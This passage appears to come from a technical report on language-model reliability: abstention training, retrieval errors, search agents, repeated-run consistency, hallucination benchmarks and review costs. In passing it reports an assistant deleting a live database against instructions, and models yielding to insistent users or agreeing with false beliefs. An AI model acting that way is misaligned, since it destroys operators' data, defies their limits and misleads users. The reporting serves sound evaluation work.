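If a model's own threshold is hard to adjust, a developer can let a separate program decide whether to answer. Two studies from October 2026 compare this with training the model to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses Qwen3-14B and scores its responses against a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0, so the expected score is highest when the model answers only if its chance of being right is above t. The researchers trained four versions of the model with reinforcement learning, three times each. They also trained a selector, a modified copy of the model that reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. The table gives averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

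| | Trivia: coverage | Error rate | Score | Search queries: coverage | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best version from reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model, P(True) with Platt scaling | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
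| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On trivia, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors. Comparisons between the versions trained with reinforcement learning were inconclusive, because the differences changed direction between training runs. One likely difficulty is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. The scoring rule in effect subtracts t for every answer and adds 1 if the answer is right. If all the sampled responses are answers, they all lose the same t, so the model learns nothing from that deduction.

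On the search queries, no method did better than abstaining every time. The selector ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its probabilities, which the researchers had calibrated on trivia, were too high for these queries. Strict marking by the program made the result look somewhat worse than it was. A person who reviewed a sample of the responses found that 19 search-query answers marked wrong were right. With these corrections, the selector scored −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it did harm.

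Zhang and colleagues examine why training a model to abstain sometimes beats a filter. A system that answers a given share of questions can make fewer errors either by answering better or by withholding more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong, and corrects another five errors. That leaves 11 errors in 70 answers, or 15.7%. A filter that withheld the same 30 answers without improving the others would leave 16 errors, or 22.9%.

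They applied this analysis to TruthRL, a method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, and on 84.6% of those on which a filter based on semantic entropy abstained. TruthRL's advantage therefore came from better answers, not from better choices about when to abstain.

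This suggests a simpler method, called TAPS. It trains the model only to answer correctly, then fits a probe to the model's activations and withholds answers when the probe's confidence is low. The table compares error rates at each abstention-trained model's coverage, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

| Method that trains abstention | Its error rate | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
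|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (imitates examples of abstention) | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (reinforcement learning with changing rewards) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS was clearly better than R-Tuning and UCPO. Its lead over TruthRL was small and came entirely from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The stronger argument for TAPS is that a developer can choose any coverage by moving the cut-off, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases. Training for accuracy damaged some of the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama, so the developer has to fit the probe after that training.

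## What makes a whole system reliable in practical use?

Hospitals, law firms and online shops usually use a language model as part of a larger system, which searches for documents, keeps track of a conversation and may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result. Suppose such a system finds the right document 90% of the time, passes the right paragraph to the model 90% of the time, and the model then uses that paragraph correctly 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole system works in only 0.9³, or 73%, of cases.

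### How retrieved text enters an answer

Most assistants that look things up use a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages and builds an index of them.
2. When a question arrives, a search program ranks the passages. It either counts the distinctive words they share with the question or compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text.
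3. Software copies the highest-ranked passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual, from the question and the passages together.

In a search agent, the model also writes the search queries, reads a list of titles and short previews, and decides which pages to open.

Retrieved text makes a correct answer more likely, but the model may not follow it, because what the model learned in training still affects every token. The model usually writes citations the same way it writes the rest of the text, so it can attach a real source to a sentence that the source doesn't support.

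### Real sources and unsupported claims

*HalluHard* (2026) measures how often this happens. It has 950 starting questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then searches the web, opens the source, including PDFs, and checks whether it supports the claim. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 starting questions in each of the three non-programming subjects and checked up to five claims per response. In programming, they judged the whole response and counted it as wrong if it contained an invented installation step, import or function call.

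The table gives error rates for the two models they tested both without and with web search.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the Claude model's average error rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. It didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Claude in programming. The questions were deliberately hard and required detailed answers, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

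On the research questions, the researchers also separated false references from claims that the cited source did not support. With search, Claude's false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A claim can fail in both ways, but a program that checked only whether each reference exists would still miss at least 45 of GPT-5.2's 52 unsupported claims per hundred.

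One cause of the errors was that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models often had no way to check the details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, and the researchers think this probably explains the difference in their error rates. If so, Claude's lower error rate may be partly due to using sources that were easier to read.

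More reasoning did not replace reading the source. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude's stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as effort rose, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

Newer, stronger models don't always make fewer errors of this type. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines invented software packages in about 40,000 responses from each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The lowest rate was practically the same as that of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a 2024 study. Invented packages are a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful software under the invented name and wait for someone to install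 it.

Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools built around retrieval and found fabrication rates of up to 33%. These tools should have had an easier task than open web search, because they covered a narrow subject, drew on a curated collection and served professional users. A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to discover that the tool misstated what the court held.

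### Finding a page, opening it and using it

When a search system gives a wrong answer, the cause may lie in the search, the choice of pages or the model's use of them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* separates these causes by intervening at different stages. The researchers used two open models, Nemotron and Qwen3.5, and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They chose questions that each model had answered wrongly without evidence, then asked each one with and without that wrong answer earlier in the conversation. The agent either searched normally, received the page with the answer at the top of its first results, or received the decisive passage directly in the prompt. Each cell below gives the result without the earlier wrong answer, then the result with it.

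| | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search: right page among the results | 42%, 31% | 44%, 44% |
| Normal search: agent opened a decisive source | 19%, 8% | 24%, 32% |
| Right page listed first: agent opened a decisive source | 38%, 46% | 40%, 36% |
| Passage in the prompt: final answer correct | 46%, 35% | 92%, 84% |

Even when the decisive source was at the top of the search results, both agents left it unopened more than half the time, so a better search engine would not have solved the problem. In a separate comparison, the researchers increased the number of results per search from five to 20. The share of relevant documents the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

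Putting the passage in the prompt solved most of the problem for Qwen3.5, but Nemotron had a different fault. In 19 of 51 runs, it already had the decisive passage but kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, and then returned no answer. When it gave an answer in the required form, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. Across all conditions, the marking program rejected 23 of Nemotron's answer lines because they were in bold. A company whose software extracts answers with a similar rule would lose them too, and would probably blame the model. With only about 25 questions per model, these rates are rough, but they are enough to show that the two agents need different fixes.

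### Errors that persist in a conversation

A chat model rereads the conversation before each reply, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later answers. In *HalluHard*, between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn reappeared later, and error rates rose from turn to turn on tasks that required citations. Programming was an exception. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request and then narrow to a particular function or bug, which left fewer opportunities for fabrication.

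The search-agent researchers switched off search and measured how an earlier error affected accuracy. They gave four open models passages containing the right answer. In some cases, the passages came after a confident wrong answer from the model itself. In others, they came after a user insisted on that same wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with giving the same passages without an earlier claim.

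| | After the model's own confident error | After an insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

Three of the models almost always corrected their own mistake when given the evidence. Of the two that gave way to the user, Nemotron mostly repeated the user's claim, while gpt-oss more often declined to answer. A system that monitors only for false answers would catch the repeated claims but miss the refusals.

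In a study in *Scientific Reports*, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them up to 50 times in one conversation. Financial Express reports that the models affirmed the false statements at rates from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100 statements, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18 of those 96. In 34 of 100 sequences it rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again, so the answer a user received would have depended on when they asked.

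All seven models are now old, and GPT-3.5 did much worse than the others, so the range is a poor guide to current assistants. The differences between topics may still hold. Kelley says in *Study*, the University of Arizona's news article on the research, that every model was more susceptible on obscure subjects. Models seem to resist well-known falsehoods more easily. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected all eleven myths, even when the user posed as a firm believer.

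Active persuasion can do more damage than repetition. Tan, Chen and Lee (2025) found in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that GPT-4o answered only 27% of a set of multiple-choice exam questions correctly under sustained misleading arguments. They also stress the opposite fault, resisting a valid correction. Training a model simply to keep its answer when challenged would make that fault worse.

A model's answers can drift because of what it reads, even if nobody argues with it. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after reading 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. Those questions may have no right answer, but an assistant that reads a company's files for weeks could similarly change its answers to questions that do have one.

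A simple remedy is to have the model check its answer in a new conversation. In the repetition study, four of the seven models corrected all their false affirmations when the researchers showed them the responses this way. A developer can automate this check by sending the model only the draft answer and the evidence. The new conversation won't contain the earlier pressure, though the model will still have any misconceptions from training.

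### Success on every run

A company that processes thousands of refunds needs the system to work every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers call this measure pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is practically 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but it would greatly overstate the agent's reliability for the refund company.

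The 43% figure is based on the assumption that the agent has the same chance of failing each task. Agents with the same average success rate can have very different results on repeated runs.

| Chance of success | Average over single runs | All eight runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine-tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

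Given a 90% average and independent runs, 43% is in fact the worst possible result.

Estimating pass^k requires repeated runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. For example, if four of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because lucky results raise the square more than equally unlucky ones lower it.

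Rabanser and colleagues ran such tests on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from two sets. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other set has 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Where they could, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Results still varied, because servers combine requests differently and small rounding differences can change a token.

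Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is

(2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with an 80% success rate on every task would score 0.36 with very many runs. With five runs, chance alone raises the expected score to about 0.49, so the published scores probably flatter the agents somewhat.

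Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, and hardly at all on GAIA.

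The researchers also made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed details such as date formats. Most models coped well with these changes, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA their confidence became no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the most recent models it became worse. An operator who planned to send an agent's least confident results to a person would therefore gain little from the better calibration.

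Rabanser and colleagues measure safety separately. They rate the severity of each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1, multiply the average severity by the probability that an agent breaks a rule, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would score 0.99, so averaging this score with the others would hide the danger. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

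Two sets of tasks, each tested with one agent design, are a narrow basis for judging an industry, and most office work resembles neither set. The arithmetic of repeated runs still applies to any kind of work, and to the steps within a long task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 61% of the time, unless the agent notices and repairs its errors.

### Checking answers against their sources

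The most direct safeguard is a program that splits the answer into claims, retrieves the source cited for each one and checks whether it supports the claim. Small models trained for this can do it with little compute. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, and the checker catches 80% of these but also rejects 10% of the supported ones. It removes 24 unsupported claims and seven supported ones. Of the 69 that remain, six, or 8.7%, are unsupported. That is a large improvement on 30%, but the operator has to decide whether it is enough, and whether the system should then abstain or give a shorter answer.

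Checking an answer against a source doesn't catch errors in the source itself. If a policy document is out of date, an answer that quotes it accurately will still pass the check. Similarly, looking up a software package in a public registry catches names nobody has registered, but not a harmful package published under a plausible name. Some products leave the check to users by showing links, which helps only if users open them.

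### Tests on the operator's own data

Published results are a poor guide to how a system will do in a particular company. Two tests can lead someone choosing between the same two models to different conclusions. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-5-mini fabricated 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 56.8%, the lowest and highest rates among ten models. On *HalluHard*, which also tests whether the source supports the claim, their error rates without search were almost the same, at 76% and 80%.

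Developers' own reports may not be enough to judge whether a whole system is reliable. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical document for GPT-6 Astra gives barely any detail about the company's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026). Outside researchers usually test a model through its programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which audits how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial ideas over 20-turn conversations, points out that researchers almost never test the apps people actually use.

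The search-agent study therefore proposes a procedure for a company's own documents. For each test question, staff first identify the passages that support the right answer and that the person asking has permission to read. A confidential file that the system correctly withholds should not count as a missed document. Staff then run the question with and without an earlier wrong answer, with the right page placed first, and with the passage in the prompt. The system records its searches, the pages it opened, the exact text the model received and the reason it stopped. These records show the company whether to fix the search, the opening of pages, the model's use of evidence or its tendency to search until time runs out.

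The answer key needs checking too. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks removed, accuracy rose and the agents' calibration looked better, because agents were no longer penalized for confident answers that were right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns more generally that the choice of which agent to deploy changes with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

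Small tests also miss rare failures. A system with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of answering 100 independent test questions correctly, so a perfect score can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation rules aim for one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A trial with a few hundred questions can't measure risks that small, so an operator has to limit the possible damage in some other way.

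### Human review

The usual way to make a whole system reliable is to have a person approve each result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this review is why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

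How well review protects against errors depends on whether the reviewer can see them. Suppose a manager asks for last month's sales, and a model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. One table lists orders with their total prices, and another lists the items in each order. If the query joins the two tables and then adds up the order totals, a €100 order with three items appears in three rows and counts as €300. The database reports no error, and the manager gets a precise, plausible number. Comparing the answer with its source doesn't help, because the number did come from the database.

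A reviewer can find the mistake by reading the query, but only if they know SQL and how the company organises its tables. They could also run the query on a test database with three orders whose total they know. *From Automation to Collaboration* (2026), a survey of human review in language technology, lists checking such queries on large private databases as a difficult problem, and describes human supervision as essential but costly and hard to scale.

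Suppose a company's staff submit 1,000 queries a week, 10% of the answers are wrong, and a specialist who spends five minutes reviewing each answer catches 80% of the errors. Reviewing every answer takes 83 hours, the work of about two full-time employees, and still misses 20 errors. If the company can identify the riskiest 200 queries, and these account for 60 of the 100 errors, reviewing only those takes 17 hours and catches 48 errors. This saves four-fifths of the labour but lets 52 errors through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how people use the answers.

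Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that checking a tool's output can take up the hours it saves, and that workers under pressure are likely to cut corners. Knowing that AI makes errors gives little protection against them. The article mentions a recent book about how AI reshapes reality, in which the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations.

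For agents that act, review works best before irreversible steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability to the qualities operators should test in such systems, roughly whether people can reverse what the agent has done and keep control of what it does next. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Instructions in a prompt are only more text for the model to take into account, but a database account without permission to delete would have blocked the command.

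## How much usefulness does caution cost?

Human review takes staff time, and caution in the model also has drawbacks. A model that abstains withholds some answers that would have been right. People may like hedged wording less, and checking an answer before giving it takes extra computation.

### Right answers lost by abstaining

Suppose a model abstains on questions where its answer would have had a probability p of being right. For each question it loses p right answers on average and avoids 1 − p wrong ones. Avoiding one error therefore costs

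p / (1 − p)

right answers. The price is one right answer at p = 50% and nine at p = 90%. Abstaining is worthwhile as long as this price is below L, the cost of an error measured in right answers. (This is the answering threshold L/(1 + L) in another form.)

Caution reduces usefulness slowly at first and then faster, because a sensible system withholds its least confident answers first. In the earlier example, a model answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and more than half of its errors were among the 200 answers with the lowest confidence.

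| Answers withheld | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident 200 | 90 | 110 | 0.8 |
| Next 200 | 150 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Next 200 | 176 | 24 | 7.3 |
| Next 200 | 188 | 12 | 15.7 |

A little caution is therefore often worth the right answers it loses, but a lot of caution rarely is. The check that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5 lost about one right answer for every four errors it avoided, a lower ratio than any in this table.

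### The AA-Omniscience test

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested 36 models in *AA-Omniscience* to see how they make this trade. The test has 6,000 questions about 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, with short, exact answers that usually only an expert would know. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

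Another language model then marks each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partially right and "28.0" is wrong, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. Each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 1, so that

score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is

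wrong / (wrong + partially right + abstentions).

A hallucination rate of 86% means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time. Right answers are not in the denominator, so the rate doesn't mean that 86% of the model's answers are false.

*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) gave GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, the highest of any model at the time. Its hallucination rate was 86%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. It was therefore wrong on 0.86 × 43 = 37% of all questions. Subtracting this from its accuracy gives a score of 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the published one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on 0.26 × 84 = 22% of questions and scored about −6. Both results come from the first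 version of the test.

| | Right | Wrong | Share of answers given that were right | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 61% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 42% | −6 | −50 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for an error is 3 points instead of 1, the order reverses and the cautious Haiku model scores higher than GPT-5.5. But both then do worse than a model that never answers, which would score zero. GPT-5.5 falls below zero once the penalty exceeds about 1.5 points, and the Haiku model once it exceeds about 0.7. The Haiku model overtakes GPT-5.5 only at about 2.7 points, so it is not the best of the three choices at any penalty. It abstained on many questions, but when it answered, it was right less often than GPT-5.5. Readers therefore had more reason to doubt its answers, despite its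 much lower hallucination rate.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that well-calibrated small models may suit systems that can look up whatever the model doesn't know. This is plausible, because each abstention would then lead to a search instead of leaving the user without an answer. Searching after abstentions still wouldn't help with the 22% of questions that the model answered incorrectly.

The hallucination rate can also mislead when read alone, because it falls if a model abstains on questions it would have answered correctly. If GPT-5.5 had abstained on seven of the 57 questions per hundred that it got right, it would still have given 37 wrong answers, but out of 50 questions not answered correctly instead of 43. Its hallucination rate would have fallen from 86% to 74%. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in Artificial Analysis' overall index and the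 hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under those weights, the model would lose 0.7 points for accuracy and regain 0.6 for the lower hallucination rate, although it had only become less useful. In Artificial Analysis' August 2026 results, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, probably because it hardly ever gave an answer.

### How newer models score

In the results Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had 4.8 points, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth. The low scores reflect the questions as much as the models, because the researchers had selected questions that were hard for the models of the time.

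Scores then rose quickly, and by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 33 points. Comparing it with GPT-5.5 shows that a more cautious model can give nearly as many right answers. Gemini was right on about 55% of questions and wrong on 22%, while GPT-5.5 was right on about 57% and wrong on 37%. Per hundred questions, Gemini gave about two fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones.

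In October 2026, the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published scores, the Gemini model's hallucination rate of 11% and the Fable model's accuracy of 68%, and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

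| | Right | Wrong | Share of answers given that were right | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 93% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% | 46 | 2 |

Here the cautious model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is a good choice in its own right. Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore better for anyone to whom an error outweighs about half a right answer, and its net score stays well above zero even when an error counts as much as three right answers.

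Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead in accuracy on version 1.1, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so this ranking doesn't show which model a careful user should prefer.

A more accurate model isn't always more cautious. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of questions, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. The shares of questions answered correctly and incorrectly therefore both rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the two changes cancelled out in the score. The older model would have been better for a user who gives errors more weight than the test's scoring does.

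A model's hallucination rate can also rise even as the model improves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8, but scored 7 points more. Its additional correct answers outweighed its additional errors, at least under scoring that deducts one point per error.

All of these scores come from questions about obscure facts, in English, without web search. Jackson and colleagues also found that no model was best in every field. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, for example, while Grok 4 led in health. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the health scores than from the overall score.

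### Do people prefer confident answers?

Users may also like a cautious model less. There is fair evidence that the human raters whose judgments developers use in post-training prefer confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write in more and less assertive styles and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Compared with experts, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive text. In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported that the human ratings used to train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Reward models seem to learn the same bias. In another 2024 study, Jixuan Leng and colleagues added a confidence score to each response and found that several reward models gave higher rewards to responses with high confidence scores, whether or not the responses were good.

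Leng and colleagues then adjusted the reward to remove this preference for confident answers, which improved calibration and barely reduced the quality of the models' conversation. If that holds for larger models, much of the overconfidence that comes from ratings adds nothing that users value.

People who can recognise errors also seem to judge responses differently. Artificial Analysis cites preference studies by Harvey, a legal software company, in which human experts compared pairs of otherwise thorough responses and named hallucinations as one of the main reasons for their preferences. In Artificial Analysis's current version of Harvey's legal test, a piece of work with even one serious hallucination scores zero. A crowdworker comparing two unfamiliar claims has little to go on except tone, so crowdworkers may appear to prefer confident answers partly because they can't check them. This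 is my interpretation of two rather different kinds of evidence, and nobody has shown it directly.

#### Warmer models make more errors

Pleasing answers can also cause another problem. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to sound warmer. For training data, they took real conversations and had a model rewrite the responses in a more caring tone with the same content. They then tested the fine-tuned models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

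The warmer models' error rates were higher on all four, by an average of about seven percentage points. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It also grew when the user stated a false belief, and the warmer models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with such beliefs. For example, a warm model might be less likely to correct a user who writes "I'm feeling down, and I think the earth is flat."

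Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained versions to sound colder. These were about as accurate as the originals, so the warmth caused the damage. The warm models still scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

The study shows that this way of training for warmth reduces accuracy, but other ways might not. The training examples taught only tone, and none rewarded the model for correcting someone kindly. A developer could add examples of kind correction, or check accuracy on emotional messages before releasing a model. Until someone does this and measures the result, it is reasonable to assume that training for warmth makes models less reliable, though this may be avoidable.

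#### An older warning about avoided questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models) on tasks such as addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. They sorted the responses into right, wrong and avoidant. They counted a response as avoidant if it didn't commit to an answer or didn't address the question.

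Larger models with more instruction training were right more often, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and they gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. Even the best models failed on some tasks that people found easy. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. These results fit the idea that training a model to be helpful teaches it to answer every question.

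Since then, developers have begun releasing models that abstain a lot, such as GPT-5-mini, and strong models are no longer always the ones that guess, as Gemini 4 Carbon shows. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models knew more facts but did not consistently hallucinate less. The study may also have overstated how cautious the early models were, because it also counted off-topic responses as avoidance.

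### The price of extra computation

The remaining cost is money. Asking a model the same question several times gives better confidence estimates, but the operator pays for every sample.

This cost depends on the length of the prompt. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input that the service has processed recently costs only $0.40 per million tokens, so repeating a prompt adds little to the cost of the new responses. The table assumes responses of 1,500 tokens, including the reasoning.

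| | One sample | Five samples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, 1,000 input tokens | $0.07 | $0.31 | 4.6 times |
| Question about a long file, 100,000 input tokens | $0.86 | $1.26 | 1.5 times |

Five samples cost nearly five times as much as one for a short question, but less than half more for a question about a long contract. Most of the cost there comes from reading the contract, which happens only once. The samples can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one.

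Whether extra sampling is worth the money depends on what an error costs. Suppose four extra samples let a system cut its errors on short questions from ten to seven per hundred while answering just as many. The extra samples cost about $24 per hundred questions, or $8 for each error avoided. A law firm would readily pay that, but a free film recommendation service would not.

Operators can reduce computation by drawing extra samples only when needed. For instance, a system could draw two answers, stop if they agree, and draw three more if they don't. If the first two disagree on 30% of questions, the system draws an average of 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.9 samples per question instead of five. However, if the same wrong answer appears twice, the system accepts it without further checks.

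Longer reasoning also uses more computation, but it is meant to improve answers more than to make a model cautious. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, and its score on the company's general index rose from 58 to 66. AbstentionBench showed that letting a model reason for longer may not improve its ability to abstain.

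On AA-Omniscience, models that cost more to run tended to score higher, but Jackson and colleagues mention exceptions such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which outscored several much more expensive models, including GPT-5. Probes and RLCR add almost no running cost, and RLCR hardly reduces accuracy. The developer pays for them once, during training, so they make most sense for a system that will answer a great many questions.

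### More answers at the same error rate

A cautious system withholds some right answers because it can't tell exactly which of its answers are wrong. If it could, it would withhold only the wrong ones. Better confidence estimates bring it closer to that ideal, so it can answer more questions at the same error rate.

Suppose a second model gets the same 800 of 1,000 questions right as the model in the earlier example, but its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The table sorts each model's answers from most to least confident and counts the errors in each group of 200.

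| | Errors, original confidence | Errors, better confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 200 | 4 | 2 |
| Next 200 | 12 | 4 |
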